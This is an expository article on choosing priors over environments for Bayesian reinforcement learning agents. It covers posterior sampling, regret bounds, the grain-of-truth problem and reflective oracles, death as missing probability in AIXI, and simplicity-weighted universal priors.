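# Choosing priors over environments for Bayesian and reinforcement learning agents

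## What a prior over environments is and how an agent uses it

A prior over environments is a set of weights that an agent assigns, before any experience, to the environments it might be in. The idea comes from Bayesian reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses probability theory to decide how an agent should act while it is still learning what its actions do. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it gains experience, and chooses actions by their expected value under the current weights. A poor prior mainly wastes time when mistakes do little harm, but it matters far more when they do serious damage. For example, a cleaning robot can learn which rooms gather dust by visiting them, but it needs some expectation about staircases before it reaches the first one.

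### Agent, environment and reward

At each step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. Aslanides describes the interaction in this general form in *AIXIjs*, a website of interactive demonstrations of Bayesian agents. This form allows environments with hidden state and a long memory.

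The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. The discount factor therefore determines how much reward an agent should give up now for information that will only help it later.

Most practical work assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the standard survey of the field, use an online shop as their running example. The state covers the customer's features and shopping cart, the actions are advertisements, and the transition probabilities describe how customers respond. If the shop knew those probabilities, it would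 face a pure planning problem. The best attainable value V(s) of each state s satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where R is the expected reward, P the transition probability, and the sum runs over next states s′. A computer can solve this by starting from a guess and substituting repeatedly. Learning enters when the shop does not know P. The simplest learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, which has no state at all: the agent faces the same few "arms" at every step, and each pays out with a fixed probability that the agent does not know.

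### Mixture and posterior

Write w(e) for the prior weight of environment e. The weights are positive and sum to one. Averaging the admitted environments with these weights gives the mixture, ξ = Σ w(e) · e, which is itself an environment, since it too assigns a probability to whatever might come next. After a history h, Bayes' rule replaces each prior weight by a posterior weight:

w(e | h) = w(e) · e(h) / ξ(h).

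Here e(h) is the probability that e gives to the observations and rewards in h when the agent takes the actions in h. An environment gains weight if it predicted the history better than the mixture did, and loses weight if it predicted worse.

Suppose an agent faces a two-armed bandit and has two hypotheses about it. Under the first, arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.3; under the second, the rates are reversed. Each hypothesis starts with weight 0.5, so the mixture predicts success on arm 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the agent pulls arm 1 and it succeeds, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 0.7, and the predicted success rate of arm 1 rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The prediction for arm 2 falls to 0.42, although the agent has not pulled it, solely because the prior links the success rates of the two arms.

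The mixture need not resemble any environment on the list. It initially gives both arms a success rate of 0.5, which no listed environment does. It also does not treat successive pulls as independent, because a success now raises the predicted chance of a success later. However, the agent cannot predict the direction in which its own beliefs will move. A success on arm 1 raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.7, and a failure lowers it to 0.3. Each outcome has probability one half, so the expected posterior probability is still 0.5. Leike (2016) proves the general result in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that, under the mixture, the expected posterior weight always equals the prior weight.

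### The Bayes-optimal policy

Once the agent has the mixture, it can treat it as a known environment and look for the policy with the highest expected total reward in it, called the Bayes-optimal policy. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) describes the procedure in these two steps. The Bayes-optimal policy needs no separate instruction to explore, because the mixture already includes how predictions will change with evidence, and a policy's expected total reward includes what it gains by acting on the changed predictions.

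The bandit above hardly shows this, because a failure on arm 2 is exactly as strong evidence for the first hypothesis as a success on arm 1. Both arms are therefore equally informative, and the agent does best to pull whichever has the higher predicted success rate. The two arms differ in informativeness if arm 2 instead has a known success rate of 0.52, while arm 1 still has a rate of either 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. With two pulls and no discounting, pulling arm 2 twice yields 1.04 expected successes. Pulling arm 1 first yields 0.5 expected successes. If that pull succeeds, the agent pulls arm 1 again, with a predicted rate of 0.58, and if it fails, the agent switches to arm 2, with its rate of 0.52. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, so the Bayes-optimal policy starts with arm 1 even though its predicted success rate is lower. If arm 2's known rate is 0.55, pulling it twice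 yields 1.10 and starting with arm 1 yields only 1.065, so the agent stays with arm 2 and never learns arm 1's success rate.

"Bayes-optimal" means best on average under the prior, so an agent can be Bayes-optimal and never learn which environment it is in. Leike and colleagues (2016) note in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that a Bayesian agent may not explore enough to lose its prior's bias. Whether that is a defect depends on what would have happened if the agent had taken the unexplored action.

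### Dirichlet priors and the cost of planning over beliefs

For an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, the agent needs a prior over the next-state distribution for each state-action pair. The standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter φᵢ for each possible next state i and gives the transition probabilities p a density proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ^(φᵢ − 1). When the agent sees a transition to state i, it updates the distribution by adding one to φᵢ. The predicted probability of state i is φᵢ divided by the sum of all the parameters, so the initial values act like observations made before the start. With two outcomes, the Dirichlet reduces to the Beta distribution, the usual prior for a bandit arm.

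Those initial values strongly affect how far each observation shifts the agent's predictions. In an environment with six states, setting each parameter to 1/6 is equivalent to one imaginary observation spread evenly over all six. One real transition then raises the predicted probability of the observed next state from 1/6 to 7/12. If each parameter had started at 1, the same transition would raise it only to 2/7.

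Designers commonly give each state-action pair its own independent Dirichlet prior. This keeps the arithmetic easy, but nothing the agent learns in one state changes its beliefs about another. For example, a robot that falls down one staircase does not raise its estimate of the risk of falling down the next. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a partial remedy called parameter tying, which makes chosen groups of parameters share one posterior.

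The counts hold everything the agent has learned about the transitions, so the agent needs only the physical state and the counts to plan. Duff's Bayes-adaptive MDP (2002) treats this pair, called the hyper-state, as the state of a larger MDP. Each action in the larger MDP draws the next physical state from the predicted probabilities and adds one to the count for that transition. Solving the larger MDP's Bellman equation gives the Bayes-optimal policy.

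Planning over hyper-states is hard because there are so many of them. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|ᵗ reachable hyper-states at a horizon of t steps in an environment with |S| states. The Chain problem, a widely used test with five states, already has nearly ten million at ten steps. For bandits with independent arms, a 1979 theorem of Gittins lets the agent avoid this growth by computing an index for each arm separately and pulling the arm with the largest index. But the theorem requires that pulling one arm not change beliefs about the others, so it does not cover even the small two-hypothesis bandit above.

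*Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) proposes a finer measure of how hard planning is: the worst-case number of steps until the agent has nothing more to learn about its environment. After that point, the Bayes-optimal policy is the same as the ordinary optimal policy, so the planner can stop tracking beliefs. Before then, practical planners use approximations. Some search only a limited number of steps ahead through the hyper-states, and others sample branches of the search tree instead of visiting them all.

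### Posterior sampling

An agent can use much less computation if it doesn't plan over beliefs. Instead, it draws one environment at random from its posterior, finds the best policy for that environment as though it were the true one, follows the policy for a while, updates the posterior and draws again. Thompson proposed the idea for bandits in 1933, and Strens extended it to reinforcement learning in 2000. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved the first performance guarantee for the MDP version and named it PSRL. PSRL solves one ordinary MDP per episode, where an episode is a run of fixed length after which the environment resets.

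An uncertain agent explores because it draws different environments and so tries different policies, each with the probability that it is the best one. As the posterior concentrates, the draws vary less. The agent keeps each draw for a whole episode because, if it redrew at every step, it could set out for a distant state and turn back halfway. For general environments without episodes, Aslanides has the agent redraw once per effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining discounted reward is negligible.

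In the bandit, after one success on arm 1, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls arm 1 again, with an expected reward of 0.58. Posterior sampling draws the first hypothesis with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, so it pulls arm 2 30% of the time and its expected reward is 0.532. Osband and colleagues state that PSRL is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy. The difference grows with the size of the possible loss. If the posterior gives weight 0.1 to an environment in which some action is ruinous, a Bayes-optimal agent takes both that probability and the size of the loss into account. A posterior-sampling agent draws a harmless environment nine times out of ten and then acts as if the danger did not exist.

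### Regret and Bayesian regret

To compare such rules, researchers measure regret, the reward an agent loses relative to a reference policy, normally the best policy for the true environment. In the bandit, the reference policy always pulls the better arm, so each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to expected regret. Ordinary, or frequentist, regret holds the true environment fixed, while Bayesian regret averages over environments drawn from the prior. The first pull adds 0.2 to Bayesian regret whichever arm the agent picks, because that arm is the worse one half the time. The second pull adds 0.12 under the Bayes-optimal policy and 0.168 under posterior sampling.

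Osband and colleagues showed that the Bayesian regret of PSRL grows no faster than τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the total number of steps. They also compared it with UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by acting on the most favourable MDP the data still allow. One test was RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent must swim against a current to reach the large reward. With a reset every 20 steps, total regret over 10,000 steps was 68.8 for PSRL and 1,260 for UCRL2. Without resets, the figures were 106 and 3,640. PSRL also had lower regret on randomly generated MDPs, but RiverSwim is stronger evidence because the random MDPs were drawn from the same prior that PSRL started with.

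Goo and Hong (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that unmodified PSRL has Bayesian regret of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, over K episodes of H steps. For large K, no algorithm can improve on this rate under the least favourable prior. Earlier bounds this tight needed assumptions such as independent Dirichlet priors, but the new bound holds for any prior, including one that links states, rewards and transitions. It does assume that the agent can sample exactly from its posterior, which may be hard with a complex prior.

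All these guarantees are averages over the prior, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the algorithm can still do badly in individual environments. Osband and colleagues show in an appendix that if the Bayesian regret is R, the expected regret within a family of environments with total prior weight p can be as high as R/p. For a family with a weight of one in a million, the guarantee is a million times weaker. In 2015, Liu and Li found a weaker dependence on p for posterior sampling with two arms and two candidate models, as in the bandit above. When the true model has a small prior weight p, regret grows at most like √(T/p), and a lower bound of the same order shows that regret does depend on p in this way. Cutting the true model's weight from 1% to 0.01% makes that bound ten times larger.

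### What the prior is not

The prior specifies how likely each environment is, the reward function assigns value to what happens in it, and a decision rule such as Bayes-optimal planning or posterior sampling uses both to produce a policy. A designer can change any one of these without changing the others. For example, Aslanides describes knowledge-seeking agents that keep the prior and planning of an ordinary Bayesian agent but replace the reward, so that they maximise information. They explore much more than the ordinary agent with the same prior.

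From the outside it can be impossible to tell which input a designer has changed. A Bayes-optimal agent ranks policies by a sum over environments of weight times utility, so doubling the weight of one environment has the same effect as doubling all the utilities in it. In the bandit, an agent with weights 0.7 and 0.3 behaves exactly like an agent with equal weights for which a success is worth 1.4 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second. Later evidence does not separate them, since it multiplies the same products by the same likelihoods. (The multipliers have to apply to how much a success matters and must stay out of the reward signal, or the agent could read off the true hypothesis from its first success.)

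Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, show how to separate an agent's probabilities from the value it places on rewards. They hold the value of rewards fixed and ask for a decision on every possible contract, which lists a payoff for each event that might occur. If the decisions satisfy four consistency axioms, exactly one set of probabilities explains them. Watching the agent at a single task does not provide all these decisions, and Sunehag and Hutter note that a decision maker built for one task need not have implicit probabilities at all.

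Whether a designer encodes a hazard in the prior or in the reward function affects how a robot responds to evidence. Suppose one robot gives weight 0.1 to an environment in which it would lose 10 units of reward by approaching the stairs. Another is certain that the stairs are harmless but receives a fixed penalty of 1 for going near them. Both expect to lose 1 unit, so they turn back at the same point. Then each watches a third robot of the same model go down the stairs safely. The first robot now gives less weight to the dangerous environment, so its expected loss falls, but the second robot's penalty stays at 1.

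## Which environments the prior admits

Choosing a prior means deciding which environments to admit and how much weight to give each one. The admitted environments are the prior's support. An environment outside the support has weight zero, and since Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it, the weight stays at zero whatever the agent observes. A small positive weight is much less limiting because evidence can increase it. An environment that starts with a weight of one in a million matches the combined weight of its rivals after about twenty observations, if each observation is twice as likely under that environment as under the rivals.

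Realisability is the condition that the true environment is in the prior's support. If that environment has positive weight w, the prior has a "grain of truth", and the mixture gives every history at least w times the probability that the true environment gives it. The mixture therefore cannot keep predicting much worse than the true environment for ever. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) restates a lemma by Hutter that, for an agent with such a prior, the value it expects from the policy it is following converges with probability one to that policy's true value. The lemma does not cover policies the agent isn't following.

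### When the truth is missing

In the earlier two-armed bandit, the agent has two hypotheses. Either arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with 0.3, or the other way round. Suppose that arm 1 actually succeeds with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with 0.9, so neither hypothesis is right. Each success on arm 1 multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3. A typical run of 100 pulls on arm 1 has 60 successes and 40 failures, which leaves the odds at (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to one. The agent is now practically certain that arm 2 succeeds 30% of the time, so it stays with arm 1 permanently and loses an average of 0.3 successes per pull.

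The agent also expects 70 successes in every 100 pulls and gets 60. The mismatch does not help it, because its only other hypothesis predicts 30, which fits even worse. Early results determine which arm it settles on. If it breaks ties in favour of arm 1, it settles there permanently with probability 0.36. Otherwise it settles on arm 2, the better arm, but with equally false beliefs about both success rates.

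The loss ends if the prior also includes the true success rates as a third hypothesis, even with a weight of only one in a million. While the agent pulls arm 1, the weight of the third hypothesis relative to the first grows by about 2% per pull on average, and the agent switches to arm 2 after roughly 600 pulls.

If the prior excludes the true environment, the posterior generally concentrates on the admitted environment that predicts the data best. A posterior probability of 99.99% therefore measures an environment only against the others that the prior admits. For example, if stairs are harmless in every environment that a robot's prior admits, reports of other robots falling cannot raise its estimate of the danger. The robot will attribute the reports to something the prior does admit, such as faulty sensors.

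Some theorists respond to missing hypotheses by replacing the single prior with a set of distributions. The more direct remedy is to enlarge the prior's support, for example to every environment that a computer program can simulate, usually with more weight on simpler ones. Even this broad class leaves out worlds that contain another agent of the same kind.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Suppose two Bayesian planners share a world, so that each one's environment includes the other's behaviour, and each has a prior that covers all and only the computable environments. Each planner has to average over every program that might describe its world, including programs that run for ever without producing an output. No algorithm can do this exactly, so neither planner is computable. An environment that contains one of them is therefore not computable either, and the other planner's prior gives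 it zero weight.

Shrinking the class usually doesn't solve the problem, because a planner over a class usually has to be more powerful than the environments in it. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. They start with a class that contains only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect for ever. The best response to any prior over these strategies is also in the class, so two Bayesian players each have a grain of truth about the other. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

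In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, observe each other's moves and act Bayes-optimally. They showed that if each player's prior has a grain of truth about the others' strategies, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the Bayes-optimal strategies for priors over that class. Later impossibility theorems suggested that no interesting class would qualify.

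### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query. Given a program, an input and a number p, the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. That program may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

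The random answers handle programs that contradict their own forecast. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is consistent with the oracle's rules.

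If a program may never produce an output, the oracle also assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so that every program defines an environment whose probabilities sum to one. The prior's support is then every environment that a probabilistic program can compute with the oracle's help, including the Bayesian mixture over all of these environments.

To choose between two actions a and b, whose values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1, the planner constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + V(a) − V(b)). This probability exceeds one half exactly when a is better, so a single query identifies the better action. The planner therefore uses only what its environments can also use, and a world containing another such planner stays inside the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that a Bayesian agent over this class keeps its grain of truth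 even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

The result assumes rewards between 0 and 1, finite sets of actions and observations, a computable discount function, and prior weights that a program can approximate from below. It also assumes the oracle, which no ordinary program can implement. However, Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable oracle exists, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The construction can therefore be approximated in principle, but it is far from a usable algorithm.

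A grain of truth does not guarantee good play either. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match while player 2 wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe a case where player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and player 2 could win every round by playing the opposite of player 1's sequence. Neither switches, because neither knows which game it is in, and each has a prior that gives very high probability to permanent zero reward after any departure from its current policy. Each prior also gives the true environment some probability, but too little for the agent to risk trying another policy.

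### Convergence in unknown games

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2016 work and repairs a gap in it. The earlier paper applied Kalai and Lehrer's theorem without constructing the class of strategies that the theorem needs. The 2025 paper constructs that class and proves that Bayesian players in a known, computable, infinitely repeated game come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. It also drops the earlier paper's condition that every player must know the others are Bayesian.

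For unknown games they use posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, because a Bayes-optimal agent may explore too little. They prove that with certain limit-computable posterior-sampling strategies, the probability that each player is within ε of its best response tends to one in any computable multiplayer game. The players need not know the rules, or even that other players exist.

This version needs a stronger assumption about the prior. The weights must sum to one, and a program must be able to compute them to any chosen precision. If the weights summed to less than one, the agent would sometimes fail to draw an environment. The simplicity-based weights common in this field often sum to less than one, so the theorem does not cover them as they stand.

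Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the impossibility theorems do not apply to their class. Nachbar's theorem (1997) requires that for every randomised strategy in the class, there is also a deterministic one whose every move the randomised strategy makes with at least some fixed positive probability. The reflective-oracle class does not meet this condition because it contains a randomised strategy that contradicts the first program on the list at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore eventually makes a move that this randomised strategy never makes. Foster and Young's theorem (2001) is about games with a small random real number added to each payoff. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players stop randomising and cannot settle into the mixed play that matching pennies requires. The new result covers only countably many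 games, so it does not allow arbitrary real perturbations.

The assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle is harder to defend. Many such oracles exist, and they can differ in how they break ties and fill in missing probability. Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to see what would justify a shared one, but they speculate that the assumption may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

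### Agents that predict themselves

In all of this work, the agent predicts its environment but not its own actions, which it chooses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead gives agents beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the environment and the agent's own policy together. Such an agent predicts what it will do as well as what it will see, and it treats its own actions as evidence about other agents that resemble it.

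A prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies shows the difference. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's choice defects, because defecting yields a higher reward whatever the copy does. An agent that predicts both choices with one model expects the copy to choose as it does, so it expects a higher reward from cooperating. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is the right way to decide, and admitting more worlds to the prior does not settle the dispute.

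Meulemans and colleagues first assume a grain of truth, which now means that the prior admits the true universe, including the agent. Under that assumption, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even while other agents are learning and changing. The agents also approach an equilibrium in which each one's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. This equilibrium condition is weaker than requiring a best response to the others' actual policies. They then construct a suitable prior, whose support includes every computable universe, from simplicity weights and reflective oracles, the same idealised device used in the earlier results.

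### The anvil problem

An agent that can predict other planners may still be unable to represent its own destruction. This objection is called the anvil problem, after an agent that drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. In the standard formalism, only actions, observations and rewards pass between the agent and its environment. The computation that chooses the actions is not located inside any environment in the prior's support, so no event in an environment can damage it.

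When the agent plans ahead, it assumes that it will still be there to choose the best action after every future observation. It can model the anvil turning its camera image black, but not the anvil destroying the agent or making it reason badly from then on. Experience does not correct this mistake, because an agent that has survived has only seen histories in which its reasoning continued.

The objection is strong against a prior that admits only environments in which the agent can always keep earning reward, but weaker against a prior over a broad computable class. That class includes environments in which, after the anvil falls, every action has the same effect and the reward is zero forever. It also includes environments that replace the agent's chosen actions with random ones, which reduces reward as much as damage that makes the agent choose at random. An agent that gives these environments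 enough weight will avoid the anvil, even though it has no concept of its own hardware. The remaining objection is mostly that it is unclear why an agent that has never met an anvil would give enough weight to environments in which this one is harmful.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, do not mention the anvil problem, but their work offers a reply to part of it. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which plans Bayes-optimally with simplicity weights over a very broad class of programs. Some of these programs stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can filter them out. As a result, the probabilities that an environment ν gives to the next observation and reward e may sum to less than one. After a history h and an action a, the shortfall is

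L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a).

Martin and colleagues read L as the probability that the agent dies. If the environment returns nothing, the policy has no new input and takes no further action, so the interaction ends. On this reading, AIXI's prior already includes environments in which the agent can die.

They then show that an agent with missing probability in its model acts as though death were a permanent state with zero reward, although nobody has specified that reward. For any environment with missing probability, they build a second one that adds a "death" observation. This observation occurs with probability L, gives zero reward and then repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the steps after death add nothing to the sum in either.

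For this reason, the sign of the rewards matters. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example, shown here with its rewards halved. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 0.5. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 has value 0.5 and always taking action 2 has value 1/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the reward range becomes −1 to 0. Always taking action 1 then has value −0.5 and always taking action 2 has value 0, so the agent chooses the dangerous action.

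Subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best when the agent can die, because the agent loses the constant only at the steps it survives. In an ordinary environment, the subtraction doesn't affect which policy is best. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative and at least one action has nonzero value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, such an agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

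A designer can prevent the reversal by adding the death state explicitly and choosing its reward. Martin and colleagues also tentatively suggest using the reversal as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose dangers of its own.

### What survival does to the estimate

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its chance of dying, and Martin and colleagues prove that survival lowers this estimate. They compare a risky environment with a "normalised" twin that has no missing probability and keeps the same relative chances for everything the agent can observe. Each time the agent survives a risk, the twin gains weight relative to the risky environment. The risky environment never gains weight relative to the twin, because only the agent's death could favour it and the agent cannot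 learn from that.

Suppose the risky environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and the two environments start with equal weight. The agent initially estimates a 5% chance of dying at the next step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on the risky environment by 0.9. After 20 steps the estimate is about 1.1%, and after 50 it is about 0.05%. If the environment is the risky one, the chance of dying at the next step is still 10%.

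The agent's reasoning is sound. Only about one agent in 200 survives 50 steps in the risky environment, so an agent that is still alive has good evidence that its environment is safe, if its initial weights were reasonable. But the rare survivor in a risky environment has the same evidence. Martin and colleagues prove that for AIXI, with its simplicity weights and a computable true environment, the estimated chance of death along the path the agent takes tends to zero as it survives, whatever the real chance is.

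This decline occurs only as the agent repeatedly takes the risky action and survives. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps. The risky environment and its twin make identical predictions about the safe action, so their relative weights never change, and the agent goes on believing that the jump might kill it. A prior can therefore keep an agent from trying an action indefinitely.

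### How far the death reading goes

The mathematics shows that AIXI's model can represent an end to its interaction, but gives little reason to think the model will predict one when the agent is likely to die. A program can stop producing output for reasons unrelated to the agent's death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They find it just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, which means considering every way of distributing it over possible continuations.

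If a planner assumes the worst of those continuations and the lowest possible reward is zero, it values the gap exactly as if it were death. The two readings give different values when rewards run from −1 to 0, because death is then worth zero, the best outcome available, while the worst continuation earns −1 at every step. A planner that treats the gap as ignorance and assumes the worst therefore does not seek it.

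Interpreting missing probability as death also leaves out injury. A robot with a damaged memory still receives observations and acts, so no probability goes missing. To represent this kind of harm, the prior has to admit environments in which the robot's later actions go wrong, or universes of the kind Meulemans and colleagues propose, in which the robot also predicts its own behaviour.

Interpreting missing probability as death also does not carry over directly to the reflective-oracle class, because the oracle fills in all the missing probability. An agent with a prior over this class can still give weight to an explicit state with zero reward and no exit, since a program can easily simulate one, but the prior alone determines how much weight such a state gets and which actions lead to it.

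## Weighting environments by simplicity

A prior over all computable environments cannot weight them equally, because there are infinitely many and the weights cannot add up to more than one. The usual rule gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can specify. Researchers call a prior universal if it gives positive weight to every environment in a broad computable class. Many priors meet this definition, and some of them make an agent behave very badly.

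### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no much shorter program prints them. In the same way, K(e) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment e, and the simplicity weight of e is

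w(e) = 2^(−K(e)).

Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion.

The weights add up to at most one as long as no program is the beginning of another. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). No two programs can come up in the same sequence of tosses, so the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most one.

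Simplicity weights let an agent generalise. Suppose a robot has fallen down nine staircases. "Every staircase is dangerous" and "every staircase except the tenth is dangerous" fit its experience equally well, but the second takes more bits to describe because it has to single out the tenth. If it takes 8 more bits, the first has 256 times the weight.

Which environments count as simple depends on the language in which the designer measures length. If a language had a short word for "every staircase except the tenth", the robot would expect the tenth to be safe. In Pruss's (2026) example, a population of ravens of one colour gets a much higher probability than a mixed one, because a shorter formula describes it. He considers the choice of language the big problem, since nobody knows a language that divides up the world exactly as nature does, and without one the choice is arbitrary.

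### Solomonoff prediction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using such weights to predict a sequence of bits. The predictor averages all the admitted hypotheses into a mixture M and predicts the next bit from the probabilities M assigns to the possible continuations. The predictor takes no actions, and it sees the next bit regardless of what it predicted.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, bounds how much worse the mixture can predict than any hypothesis in it. A predictor's loss at each step is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so its total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x. The mixture contains each hypothesis e with weight w(e), so M(x) is at least w(e) · e(x). Taking logarithms shows that on every sequence, however long, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of e by at most −log₂ w(e), which is K(e) bits under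 simplicity weights.

If a program of K bits generates the sequence, that program has zero loss, so the mixture loses at most K bits in total. Each time the mixture gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so it can make at most K such mistakes, even if the sequence is infinite.

Advocates often present this result as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg doubts that it is one, because the guarantee comes from giving every hypothesis positive weight. Any other positive weights would also give a constant bound, and simplicity only affects which hypotheses get the smallest constants.

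No computable predictor can be reliable on all computable sequences. Given any computable predictor, another program can run it and, at each step, output a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963. The argument doesn't apply to a universal predictor, because such a predictor is uncomputable, but any approximation that a real system runs is computable and so loses the full guarantee.

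### Changing the reference machine

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can affect complexity. For any two suitable universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program for U that runs programs written for V. Any program for V becomes a program for U when the interpreter is placed in front of it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to LISP and Python, showing that a single constant bounds the difference between a string's complexities in the two languages, whatever the string. Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, expected the difference between reasonable machines to be hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

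For a predictor, the theorem means that changing the machine adds only a bounded number of errors. If a sequence has a 100-bit program on V and the interpreter takes 300 bits, the upper bound on mistakes rises from 100 for a predictor based on V to 400 for one based on U. Over a long enough sequence, the extra 300 are a negligible fraction of the predictions.

Differences between universal machines matter a great deal over a short sequence of data. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller takes a string of a million random bits and builds a machine that prints it on the input "0". On the input "1" followed by any program, the machine runs that program as an ordinary universal machine would. The new machine is therefore still universal, but the string's probability rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than one half.

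### From prediction to action

AIXI is a theoretical agent that extends Solomonoff prediction to choosing actions. The programs in its prior receive the agent's actions and return observations and rewards, and AIXI follows the Bayes-optimal policy for the mixture ξ of these programs. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the discounted sum of rewards by the sum of the discount weights puts values on the same scale, so a value of 0.2 is equivalent to a reward of 0.2 at every step.

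A forecaster who predicts sunshine still finds out if it rains, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. As in the cliff example, its experience never distinguishes environments that differ only in the results of actions it doesn't take. The agent still relies on its predictions about those actions when deciding not to take them, so a false prediction can permanently affect its choices and reduce its reward at every step.

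Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. They prove this by constructing two universal priors that make AIXI misbehave.

### The indifference prior

The indifference prior is for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, after which reward no longer counts. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that reads the first m bits of each program as switches, one for each step, and runs the rest as an ordinary program. If the switch for a step is 1, the machine changes the agent's action from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 before passing it to that program.

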